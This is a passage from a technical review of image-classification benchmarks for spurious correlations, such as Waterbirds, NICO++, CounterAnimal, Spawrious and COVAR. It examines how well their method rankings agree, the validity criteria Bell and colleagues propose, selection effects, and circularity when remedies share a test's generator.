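With 19 unrelated pairs of scores, chance often produces a correlation as large as 0.4 in either direction, so the values for NICO++ and ImageNetBG are hard to tell from zero. The two strongest rank correlations are less likely to be due to chance. On CelebA, one method (MMD) scored 24.4%, which lowers Pearson's r. Without MMD, r would be 0.70.

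The ranking of methods on Waterbirds agrees best with the rankings on two sets of photographs and least with the ranking on the other pasted test, a pattern that pasting would not produce. One of the photograph sets, MetaShift, also has the background as its spurious feature.

### Why DFR changes places

DFR's poor result on NICO++ recurred when Yang and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with 11 networks that differed in design or pre-training. DFR beat standard training on Waterbirds with all 11, but on NICO++ it did worse than standard training with eight of them and better with only one.

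The cause is probably the way DFR used the group labels. NICO++ has up to 360 groups, many of them small, and balancing them probably left too little data to retrain a layer that sorts images into 60 classes. Average accuracy also fell, from 84.5% to 75.6%. In a second comparison, Yang and colleagues withheld the group labels, so DFR could balance only the classes. It had the best score on both benchmarks, 89.0% on Waterbirds and 38.0% on NICO++.

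The correlation between Waterbirds and NICO++ depends heavily on DFR. With group labels, removing DFR raises the correlation from −0.15 to 0.18. When the labels are withheld, removing DFR lowers it from 0.39 to −0.12. DFR therefore accounts for most of the finding that the two benchmarks rank methods in opposite ways.

The scores on NICO++ are also coarse. Bell and colleagues reran the methods with Yang and colleagues' code and got 33.33% for group DRO, 35.56% for resampling and 37.78% for focal loss, which gives difficult images more weight. Each figure is an average over three runs, and these are exactly the averages that would result if zero, one and two of the runs, respectively, scored 40% and the rest scored 33.3%. A score of 33.3% is impossible in a group of 50 photographs, the usual size in the test set, so the worst group must be a different size. If it has 15 photographs, for example,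 classifying one more correctly raises the score from 33.3% to 40%.

Focal loss had the best NICO++ score in Bell and colleagues' runs, but in Yang and colleagues' table it beat only three of the other 18 methods. On Waterbirds, DFR did best in Bell and colleagues' runs, while LISA, which blends pairs of training images, did best in Yang and colleagues' table. This may be partly because Yang and colleagues chose settings by test score in this comparison, while Bell and colleagues used the validation set. When rankings on the same benchmark differ this much, there is little reason to expect rankings on two different benchmarks to match closely.

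### Three criteria for a benchmark

Bell and colleagues do not treat all disagreement as a fault, since two benchmarks may measure different things. They propose that a benchmark for spurious correlations should meet three criteria:

- **ERM failure:** standard training should do much worse on some groups than on others. The measure is the standard deviation of accuracy across groups.
- **Discriminative power:** different methods should get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
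- **Convergent validity:** the benchmark should agree with benchmarks that pose a similar problem, and disagree with those that don't.

To apply the last criterion, Bell and colleagues need a number for how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. They train the same network twice, once in the standard way (M_ERM) and once with a weight on each image (M_RW). The weight is the size of the training set divided by the size of the image's group, so in Waterbirds a waterbird on land counts about 86 times and a landbird on land about 1.4 times. If X and Y are the images and labels of the worst group in the test set,

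K = log [ P(Y | X, M_RW) / P(Y | X, M_ERM) ]

K is high when reweighting makes the correct labels much more probable. With natural logarithms, a K of 1.32 means the correct labels are about 3.7 times as probable under the reweighted network. K depends on the network as well as the data, so Bell and colleagues do not compare K values for image networks with those for language models.

In tests on altered copies of Waterbirds, K rose when the link between bird and background was stronger or the birds had added noise, and fell when the backgrounds had added noise or were plain grey. A version of K that uses group DRO instead of reweighting gave almost the same values.

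For each benchmark, they then plotted its correlation with the others against the difference in K and fitted a line. Convergent validity is the steepness of the line's downward slope. A value of 0.41 means the correlation drops by 0.41 for each unit of difference in K.

| Benchmark | K | ERM failure | Discriminative power | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
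| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |

Waterbirds and Citybirds, both made by pasting, tie for the highest convergent validity in the study. ImageNetBG, also made by pasting, meets none of the criteria. NICO++ has an ERM failure of 11.14, so its groups differ a lot in accuracy, but its K is −0.47, which means that reweighting makes the worst group's labels less probable. Bell and colleagues conclude that spurious correlation is not a main reason NICO++ is difficult. On this reading, its disagreement with Waterbirds is a reason not to use NICO++ to study spurious correlations, but it is not evidence against pasted images.

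### What a low K can hide

Other evidence supports that reading of NICO++. Yang and colleagues measured how strongly label and attribute are associated in each dataset's training data, on a scale from 0 to 1. Waterbirds scores 0.67, MetaShift 0.13, CelebA 0.11 and NICO++ 0.04. They do not list NICO++ among the datasets with a spurious correlation. In their classification, its difficulties are that the numbers of images are uneven and that some combinations of object and context appear in the test but never in training.

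The missing combinations also make K hard to interpret, because reweighting cannot help a group that has no training images. In the 100% correlation setting of Waterbirds, the background is the main reason the networks fail. Yet K would probably also be close to zero or negative there, since group DRO did worse than standard training in Roder and Schweighofer's runs. A low K can therefore mean either that the background does little harm or that the training set has no counterexamples for reweighting to use.

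For ImageNetBG, K is near zero by construction. The dataset has no background labels, so its groups are the nine classes, which are equally large. Reweighting therefore gives every image the same weight, so the reweighted network is trained in the standard way. In Yang and colleagues' table, reweighting and standard training have identical scores on ImageNetBG.

The ERM failure of 0.65 for ImageNetBG is also puzzling. Yang and colleagues report that standard training reaches 88.4% accuracy on average and 81.0% on the worst class. With nine classes, those figures imply a standard deviation of at least 2.6 points. Bell and colleagues may have defined the groups differently for this measure. In any case, comparing classes doesn't show whether a network relies on the background. Xiao and colleagues' comparison of Mixed-Same with Mixed-Rand does, but ImageNetBG leaves out Mixed-Same. ImageNetBG's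 failure on these criteria is therefore weak evidence about pasted tests in general.

Yang and colleagues' other results suggest that the type of problem matters more than the type of image. Rebalancing the data for a network's last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on average where the main problem was a spurious correlation, but lowered accuracy by 0.4 points where the test contained combinations or subclasses missing from training. The datasets with such gaps include both photographs (NICO++ and the animal dataset Living17) and pasted images (ImageNetBG).

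*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* more broadly criticizes benchmarks whose test data differ from the training data. Standard training often does best on popular benchmarks of this kind, and networks that do better on familiar data also tend to do better on the new data. According to the paper, this happens because the benchmarks don't include changes in spurious correlations that would harm a network relying on them. A benchmark of photographs made without pasting can therefore still be a poor test of reliance on backgrounds.

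Low agreement does not show that either benchmark is badly made. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies a similar design to 56 AI benchmarks, grouped by the concept each is meant to measure. Rankings agreed more among benchmarks for the same capability concept than among those for the same safety concept. The paper does not attribute this to poor construction, because a safety concept may combine several distinct properties. Robustness to backgrounds may also combine different skills, such as making good use of 56 counterexamples and coping without any.

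### Whether Citybirds props up Waterbirds

Bell and colleagues made Citybirds to check their own method. It uses the Waterbirds script and group sizes, but with urban and rural scenes instead of water and land. They expected the two benchmarks to be equally valid, so the tie at 0.41 shows that the calculation behaves as intended but does not independently support Waterbirds.

Citybirds is also one of the points used to fit the line for Waterbirds. The two have the same K, so this point lies at a difference of zero, and agreement there should be high because they share birds and a script. That favours a downward slope but does not guarantee a steeper one, which depends on the other points. NICO++ lies at the other end, with a difference of 1.79, and should affect the slope at least as much. Fitting the line without Citybirds would show how much the Waterbirds result depends on it.

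LISA did best on Waterbirds, with 86.98%, but reweighting did best on Citybirds, with 90.50% to LISA's 88.52%. Changing only the scenes changed the best method, so if the best method also differed between Waterbirds and a set of photographs, that alone would not suggest that pasting was the cause.

The slope also measures how quickly agreement falls, not how high it is. A benchmark could agree only moderately with its closest neighbours and still get a high value if it agreed even less with distant ones. Apart from Citybirds, the benchmark closest to Waterbirds in K is CheXpert, which contains chest X-rays grouped by the patients' race and gender. Agreement with CheXpert would suggest that Waterbirds is a reasonable test of how methods handle small groups, but it would not show that Waterbirds predicts how a classifier treats birds in unusual places.

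### No background swapping among the methods

None of the 20 methods that Yang and colleagues describe pastes objects onto new backgrounds. Most of them reweight or resample images, retrain the last layer, or train the network to produce features that are similar across groups. Mixup and LISA come closest to making new scenes, but they blend whole images. Bell and colleagues count 22 methods, so at most a couple could paste objects this way.

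The disagreement between benchmarks is therefore not direct evidence of circularity. For the same reason, the high convergent validity of Waterbirds does not justify background swapping. A benchmark can rank reweighting methods much as other benchmarks do and still favour a method that imitates the script used to build its images. Suppose 19 methods keep the same order on Waterbirds and on photographs, and a twentieth, which pastes images, comes first on Waterbirds and tenth on photographs. The rank correlation over all 20 would still be about 0.93, so it would not reveal the pasting method's advantage on Waterbirds.

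A direct test would add several pasting methods to the comparison and check whether they fall further in the rankings than other methods do when moving from pasted to photographic benchmarks. Chang and colleagues came closest when they compared altered images with a saliency penalty on both Waterbirds and wildlife photographs, but they tested only a few methods.

### Choosing a method for household photographs

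Bell and colleagues also tested whether K can help someone choose a method for a new dataset. They compared three options: the method with the best average over all benchmarks, the method with the best average over the benchmarks that met their criteria, and the method that did best on the benchmark whose K was closest to the new dataset's.

Their most realistic trial used Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world. The task was to sort the objects into 42 classes, and the groups were geographic regions. The closest benchmark was NICO++.

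| Basis for the choice | Method chosen | Worst-group accuracy on Dollar Street |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all benchmarks | Group DRO | 58.65% |
| Average over valid benchmarks | Resampling | 58.81% |
| Benchmark with the closest K | Focal loss | 59.25% |

The order matches Bell and colleagues' prediction, but the whole range is 0.6 points, and they report no variation between runs. The choice of focal loss also rests on its narrow win on NICO++, which may depend on a single run. Dollar Street itself has a low K, and Bell and colleagues question whether methods for spurious correlations are the right remedy for its regional differences.

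They repeated the exercise with seven of the benchmarks, treating each in turn as the new dataset. Counting Dollar Street, the method chosen from the closest benchmark was the best or tied for best in five of eight cases. On average, the chosen method was 0.3 points better than group DRO and 0.5 points worse than resampling. Most of the deficit against resampling comes from MetaShift, the photographic benchmark whose task is most like that of Waterbirds. The closest benchmark to MetaShift was a set of coloured digits, which led them to choose LISA. LISA scored 72.3% on MetaShift, while resampling scored 80.0%.

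## Tests made from photographs or by image generators

Detecting pasted outlines doesn't help a classifier on a test made without pasting. Researchers make such tests by sorting ordinary photographs by background, or by using an image generator to create or edit images. Both approaches have their own problems, many of which come from how researchers select the images.

### Photographs sorted by a classifier

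*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced CounterAnimal, a collection of photographs built specifically to test CLIP, because most earlier tests targeted the mistakes of networks trained on ImageNet. Zaazou and Thomas tested BAP on photographs from CounterAnimal, and Rubinstein and colleagues used the collection for OCCAM.

They downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, using animal names from ImageNet's list of classes. They manually removed photographs that had wrong labels, damaged pixels or several kinds of animal, or in which the animal was mostly hidden or too small. They then gave each photograph one of 14 background labels, such as grass, snow, water or sky, leaving out any that were hard to label.

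In the last step, one version of CLIP classified every photograph, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as options. Wang and colleagues kept an animal if CLIP's accuracy on it varied by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, the photographs on the background with the highest accuracy became the easy group, and those on the background with the lowest became the hard group. This left 45 animals, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. Polar bears, for example, are easy on snow (97.6% correct) and hard on grass (70.9%).

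Unlike background-swapped images, these photographs have no pasted edges and don't come from CUB or Places, and the surroundings affect how the animal looks.

The CLIP model that sorted the photographs got 67% of the easy ones and 37% of the hard ones right, a drop of 30.2 points. Three other versions of CLIP with the same architecture but different training data dropped by 22.2 to 24.2 points. Some of the difference is probably a selection effect, because the test uses the backgrounds on which the sorting model did best and worst, and chance variation in its results on those photographs adds to the gap. With about 160 easy and 130 hard photographs per animal, the difference between two backgrounds has a standard error of up to six points, which is more than the threshold for keeping an animal. Chance can't explain most of the gap, though, since every animal in the collection had a drop of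 at least ten points. Using half of the photographs to choose the backgrounds and the other half to measure the drop would remove the selection effect.

Wang and colleagues concluded instead that their procedure had overfitted mainly to the caption and not to the model. They had sorted the photographs with a single caption for each class, "A photo of" plus the name. When they averaged over 80 captions, the sorting model's drop fell to 23.5 points. But the new captions also reduced the drops of the other three versions, by 3.4 to 5.5 points, and the sorting model still had the largest drop. For a few animals, the background that was hard for the sorting model also isn't the harder one for other models. Another CLIP model trained on the same pictures recognised beavers nine points better on grass, their hard background, than in water.

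### Changing the classifier that does the sorting

Networks trained on ImageNet had smaller drops on CounterAnimal than CLIP models with a similar architecture. To check their procedure, Wang and colleagues repeated it using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet to sort the photographs. The table shows the drop from easy to hard photographs in points, with averages calculated from their results for 28 versions of CLIP and 15 ImageNet networks.

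| Model | Sorted by CLIP | Sorted by ImageNet ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 23.3 | 18.3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 (OpenAI's version) | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/32 | 15.5 | 22.9 |
| Average of CLIP models | 17.1 | 15.7 |
| Average of ImageNet networks | 14.0 | 21.9 |

ImageNet networks and CLIP each look more robust when the other is used to sort the photographs. Wang and colleagues had expected this, because the two kinds of model were trained on different pictures and so learned different links between animals and backgrounds. The training method seems to matter much less. In one of their experiments with coloured digits, CLIP's training method and ordinary supervised training both scored about 50% when the colours were misleading.

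A photographic test can therefore be circular too, because a classifier selects the images. This selection can also affect the measured results of a remedy. If a CLIP model got some of the hard photographs wrong by chance, almost any retraining of that model should raise its score on them a little. Comparing the remedied model with one retrained in an unrelated way would show the size of this effect.

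Wang and colleagues also checked whether the hard backgrounds are uncommon in the kind of data used to train CLIP. They retrieved the 100 closest matches to each animal's name from LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web pictures, and counted the backgrounds. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals and the hard one for seven, with one tie. Ptarmigans, which Zaazou and Thomas used in their tests, are an exception, with 13 pictures on snow and 15 on grass. Many of the counts are tiny, but together they support the idea that the easy backgrounds were more common in CLIP's training data.

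Another risk with photographs from the web is that a model trained on web pictures may already have seen them or similar ones. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) measured how much this helps CLIP on ImageNet and its variants. The study removed pictures from CLIP's training data until the rest were about as similar to the test images as ImageNet's own training set is. Accuracy fell most on sketches, by 11% of its previous value. Similar training pictures therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's performance on those tests, but the study did not cover collections like CounterAnimal.

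*SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a network's internal representations, uses CounterAnimal's easy photographs for training and validation and its hard ones for testing. This is a photographic version of the 100% correlation setting, since each animal appears on only one kind of background in training. However, the background predicts the label less well than in Waterbirds, because grass is the easy background for 15 of the 45 animals. Detecting grass is not enough to distinguish a lion from a bittern, for example.

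### How much of the CounterAnimal gap is due to backgrounds

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, object that a lower score on the hard photographs doesn't show that the background caused it. A flamingo in water is usually standing, for instance, while one against the sky is usually flying, so the difference in pose may make one group harder to recognise. Sky is one of the two backgrounds for six of the 45 animals. For three others, one of the backgrounds is a person, such as a hand holding a dung beetle, and those photographs are probably taken from closer up.

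Agarwal and colleagues measured the role of the background in one CLIP model's errors. The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The researchers attribute 6.23% of the errors on the easy set and 7.26% of those on the hard set to the background.

These two percentages appear to be shares of the errors, not of all photographs, because confusion between similar animals accounts for 60.4% in the same breakdown, which is more than the total error rate on either set. The table converts them on that assumption.

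| | Easy | Hard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors, as a share of photographs | 32.1% | 46.6% | 14.5 points |
| Errors due to the background, as a share of errors | 6.23% | 7.26% | 1.0 point |
| Errors due to the background, as a share of photographs | 2.0% | 3.4% | 1.4 points |

Errors due to the background are about 70% more frequent in the hard photographs, but this increase accounts for only about a tenth of the 14.5-point gap.

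The attribution uses a method called Concept Cluster Importance (CCI). CLIP divides a picture into square patches and calculates a vector for each. CCI sorts the patches into seven clusters with similar vectors, so that one cluster might cover an animal's head and another the water around it. It then hides one cluster at a time and measures how well the picture still matches the label that CLIP chose. If *s* is the original similarity between picture and label, and s_k is the similarity with cluster *k* hidden, the weight of that cluster is

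w_k = (s − s_k) / Σ_j (s − s_j)

The weights form a map of the regions that supported the label. A segmentation network outlines the objects, and Agarwal and colleagues attribute an error to the foreground or the background according to how much the map overlaps with each. For foreground errors, they ask GPT-4o whether the chosen class and the correct one look alike.

Parts of this procedure hold up well. On ImageNet photographs, the network's outlines had an average overlap of 0.93 with reference outlines, where 1 is a perfect match. When Agarwal and colleagues erased pixels in CCI's ranked order, CLIP's accuracy fell faster than with any rival method. According to the supplement to the conference version of *Concept Regions Matter* (2026), 41 people preferred CCI's maps to those of three other methods in 91.2% of comparisons. This preference shows that the maps look sensible, but not that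 they are correct.

CCI probably underestimates the background's role, partly because its map shows why the wrong label scored well, not why the right one scored badly. Suppose CLIP normally recognises polar bears partly by the snow. When a polar bear is shown on grass, the label "polar bear" scores lower, and the label for another white animal may score highest. The map for that label would then point to the bear's fur, although the missing snow caused the error.

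The background can also cause a model to confuse similar animals. A ptarmigan on grass looks a lot like a prairie chicken, and grass is the prairie chicken's easy background. In Wang and colleagues' results, when OpenAI's version of the same CLIP architecture got a hard photograph wrong, the right animal was among its five best guesses 73% of the time. When the right answer ranks that high, a small influence from the background could change the model's top guess.

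The 2025 paper describes CCI as hiding patches at every layer of the network, but the supplement describes hiding them only in the last block. Earlier blocks have already mixed information about the scene into the patches on the animal, so hiding the background in the last block removes only part of its influence. The segmentation network also counts other prominent objects as foreground, so the analysis does not count an error caused by a bucket beside the animal as a background error.

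Waterbirds allows a rough check because its backgrounds don't depend on the bird's pose or size. *Concept Regions Matter* reports that CCI gave the background an average weight of only 16% on the Waterbirds images that CLIP got wrong. Some of those errors have other causes, but the figure seems low for a dataset built to make models rely on backgrounds.

Removing the background is a more direct test. When Rubinstein and colleagues turned it grey, the CounterAnimal gap shrank by about 40%, whereas CCI attributes a tenth of the gap to backgrounds. The two experiments used different versions of CLIP, and neither figure is precise, but both support the main objection that much of the gap comes from something other than the background. Wang and colleagues had removed photographs with hidden or small animals, which limited two of the possible causes, but they did not match the groups for pose.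 A stricter test could compare only standing flamingos, though it would have far fewer photographs.

### Photographs found by searching for a context

*NICO++* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) collects its images through web searches and doesn't depend on a classifier's mistakes. It covers 80 kinds of object, each searched for together with a context, as in "dog sitting on grass". More than 32,000 such searches produced over a million images. Two people checked each image, and the dataset contains the roughly 232,400 that both approved. Each kind of object appears in ten contexts shared by all 80 kinds and in ten of its own.

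The shared contexts give researchers some control over the correlation without editing any pictures. They can train on cars on grass and trucks on water and then test on the reverse, as Zaazou and Thomas did. Group size limits this approach, since most combinations of object and shared context are guaranteed only about 200 images. A training set with a 95% correlation might then have 190 cars on grass and ten on water, far fewer than the corresponding groups in Waterbirds.

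The contexts in NICO++ also cover more than backgrounds. "Water" includes swimming, so a dog in that group may be wet and half submerged. Contexts specific to one kind of object include actions, colours and camera angles. Pose and visibility may therefore contribute as much as the background to the low worst-group scores, which would fit the low K that Bell and colleagues found.

Searching by phrase may also favour clear, typical pictures, because someone must have described both the object and its context. CLIP classifies 88.4% of the older NICO dataset correctly without training on it, according to *Concept Regions Matter*. It has difficulty with only a few combinations, such as cars in water, where its accuracy is around 30%. In the examples where CLIP labels such a car as a ship, the CCI map covers the water and sky.

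MetaShift groups photographs from Visual Genome, an existing collection, by the other objects they show, so a sofa can indicate that a cat is indoors. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Spawrious* that NICO and MetaShift label the context of each photograph but have no deliberate link between context and class. In the version of MetaShift that Yang and colleagues used, the link between the animal and its setting is much weaker than in Waterbirds, which may be one reason standard training does less badly on MetaShift. Indoor photographs also differ from outdoor ones in light, distance and what the animal is doing.

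SpuCoAnimals is closer to Waterbirds. It comes with SpuCo, a software package for research on spurious correlations. Its pictures come from ImageNet and fall into four classes, each paired with a type of background: landbirds with land, waterbirds with water, small dogs with indoor scenes and big dogs with outdoor ones. The birds are also available separately as SpuCoBirds.

SpuCoBirds has the same two labels and the same two kinds of background as Waterbirds, but its images aren't made by pasting. It could help estimate *s*, the share of a Waterbirds gain that comes from the birds' own features. A researcher would train one network on Waterbirds in the standard way and another with background swapping, then compare them on SpuCoBirds photographs of waterbirds on land.

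The main problem is that most networks in this field start from weights trained on ImageNet, so they may already have learned from the same photographs with the correct species as labels. That could raise the scores of both networks and hide part of the difference between them. Networks pre-trained on other data would avoid this if that data didn't include the same photographs.

### Scenes that a generator draws whole

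Spawrious, one of the datasets on which Roder and Schweighofer tested AutoBackSwap, consists entirely of images generated by Stable Diffusion v1.4. Lynch and colleagues wrote a prompt template with gaps for the dog's breed, fur and pose, the place, and the time of day, which a program filled at random. The generator sometimes left out the dog, so a second network captioned every image, and the program kept only those whose captions contained a key word such as "dog". The final dataset has 152,064 images.

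Because the generator draws the dog and the scene together, the dog's appearance can change with its surroundings. Lynch and colleagues could still set the correlation between breed and background exactly. In the one-to-one tests, each breed appears on its main background in 97% of its images in one part of the training data and 87% in another. A method can use this difference to detect that the background is unreliable. No test image shows a breed on its main background.

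However, the labels depend on the generator. Checking that a caption contains the word "dog" doesn't confirm that the picture shows a corgi or that the corgi is on snow. If the generator draws less accurate corgis in unusual places, a classifier will make more mistakes there even if it doesn't use the background. The prompts also specify a "close up", which probably makes the dogs large. Fatima and colleagues found that backgrounds matter less when objects are large, and they note that photographers' tastes likewise give each class a typical size and position.

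Lynch and colleagues also used classifier performance to set the difficulty levels. They tried different pairings of breeds and backgrounds and called them easy, medium or hard according to how well standard training did. They offer no theoretical reason for the differences, and other researchers don't always find the same order. In Roder and Schweighofer's runs, standard training did far better on the hard one-to-one test than on the medium one.

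Group DRO, which did well on Waterbirds, barely helps here. With a ResNet-18, its average over the six tests was 63.5%, compared with 63.1% for standard training. This is probably because, as in the 100% correlation setting of Waterbirds, the training data contain no images of the combinations in the tests. The best method reached 71.9% by making the network's features similar across the two parts of the training data.

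ImageNet-D uses a diffusion model to draw objects from 113 ImageNet classes. Rubinstein and colleagues tested OCCAM on the part with unexpected backgrounds. ImageNet-D mainly keeps images that several existing models had misclassified. CounterAnimal uses the same kind of selection, which helps to explain why plain CLIP did so badly on ImageNet-D. A low score on ImageNet-D therefore shows that such failures exist, but is weak evidence of how common they are.

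### Photographs with a generated background

Agarwal and colleagues created their own benchmark, COVAR, to vary one thing at a time. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used the image-editing model Emu2 to put each object on 20 backgrounds, with instructions to change only the background. GPT-4o had suggested the backgrounds, which include a desert, a living room and a railway track. This produced 33,000 images, and 11 further changes to each brought the total to 396,000.

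Other changes include mirroring, smaller objects and new viewpoints. A version of Stable Diffusion makes an object smaller by extending the scene around it, and another generator redraws the object from a different angle. The table gives the results for one version of CLIP.

| Change to the image | Accuracy | Errors classed as due to the background |
|---|---|---|
| New background | 52.2% | 15.6% |
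| New background, mirrored | 52.3% | 13.8% |
| New background, new viewpoint | 26.1% | 16.8% |
| New background, smaller object | 25.0% | 33.9% |

On average, accuracy was 23.8 points lower on the new backgrounds than on the original photographs. This drop includes any damage from editing, just as the drop from Original to Mixed-Rand in ImageNet-9 includes any damage from pasting. COVAR has no control for editing damage, but its images could provide one. Comparing polar bears that Emu2 put on snow with polar bears that it put in a desert would keep the editing the same and change only the type of scene.

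*Concept Regions Matter* reports that people rated the edited images 4.86 out of 5 on average for preserving the object, so editing seems to have left the objects largely intact. But an object that stays the same on 20 backgrounds also keeps its original lighting and looks dry even in the sea. COVAR therefore separates object from scene much as a pasted test does, but without the hard edges.

The results for smaller objects fit the earlier evidence that object size changes how much the background matters. But the rise in background errors may come partly from how they are measured, because a very small object covers only a few of CLIP's patches, so a map that is slightly off will mostly overlap with the background. The drop for new viewpoints may reflect how well the generator redraws objects as well as how well CLIP recognises them from another angle.

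COVAR also gives a reason to doubt CCI's estimate that the background causes only 15.6% of the errors. Every background appears with the same 1,650 objects, so differences in CLIP's answers between backgrounds must come from the scenes or the editing. On railway tracks, CLIP's most frequent answers are locomotive, bullet train and freight car, two of which aren't among the 33 classes. *Concept Regions Matter* concludes from such patterns that context often guides CLIP's predictions more than the object does.

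### When the remedy uses the same generator

Using a generated test avoids the circularity of testing a pasting remedy on pasted images, but the problem can return if the remedy generates its training images. Suppose someone uses Stable Diffusion to draw corgis and labradors on many backgrounds, adds the pictures to the Spawrious training set and gets a high score. Stable Diffusion also made the Spawrious test images, so the new images have nearly the same distribution, just as background swapping recreates the Waterbirds test. Diffusion-based remedies such as DDB may use a different generator from the test, but two diffusion models can still have much in common, including their training images.

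Whether familiarity with the generator gives a remedy an advantage depends on the baseline's training images. On Spawrious, standard training also uses images from Stable Diffusion, so this familiarity can't by itself explain why a remedy does better. On ImageNet-D and COVAR, researchers usually test networks trained on photographs, so a remedy that adds images from Stable Diffusion or Emu2 would give its network familiarity that the baseline lacks.

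A model can also be related to the generator without any augmentation. Stable Diffusion v1.4 encodes its prompts with a CLIP text encoder, so it generates images to match CLIP's representation of "corgi". This may partly explain why CLIP did so well on Spawrious in Roder and Schweighofer's comparison.

The existing results only partly separate these effects. AutoBackSwap's gains on generated images of dogs show that a remedy can help without imitating the test's generator. Sauer and Geiger's generated images, by contrast, helped only a little on the pasted images of ImageNet-9. Neither experiment compares generators. Spawrious uses the same generator for training and testing, and COVAR uses the same editor for all its backgrounds.

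An experiment with two generators could measure the effect. Let g(A, B) be the gain, in points, from adding training images by generator A when generator B made the test. The part of the gain that depends on using the same generator is then

[g(A, A) + g(B, B)] / 2 − [g(A, B) + g(B, A)] / 2

If the gains are 20 and 16 points with the same generator and 13 and 11 with different ones, the average gain falls by 6 points, from 18 to 12. Spawrious would suit such an experiment, because a second generator, such as the FLUX.1 model that Roder and Schweighofer used for their vehicles, could draw new images from the same prompts. Both generators may still produce similar images, for example with sharp subjects in the middle of the frame, so the same networks would also need a test on photographs of the four breeds.

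### What each kind of test shares with background swapping

The table compares the kinds of test by the four things they can share with a background-swapping method, how well researchers can control the correlation, and how realistic the images are.

| Kind of test | Pasting artefacts | Clean split between object and scene | Image sources | Background carries no information | Control over the correlation | Realism |
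|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted images (Waterbirds, UrbanCars) | Shared | Shared | Usually shared | Shared | Full | Low |
| Photographs sorted by background (CounterAnimal, NICO++, MetaShift, SpuCoAnimals) | Not shared | Not shared | Shared only if training or pre-training used the same collection | Depends on which photographs researchers choose | Partial, and limited by rare combinations | High |
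| Photographs from new cameras (iWildCam) | Not shared | Not shared | Same kind of source, different cameras | Not shared, since habitat still helps | Very little | High |
| Scenes drawn whole (Spawrious, ImageNet-D) | Not shared, but a remedy may share the generator's traces | Not shared | Shared if the remedy uses the same generator | Mostly shared, though backgrounds may mislead | Full when the images are made to order | Medium |
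| Photographs with edited backgrounds (COVAR) | Not shared, but a remedy may share the editor's traces | Mostly shared | Shared if training used the same photographs or editor | Shared | Full | Medium |
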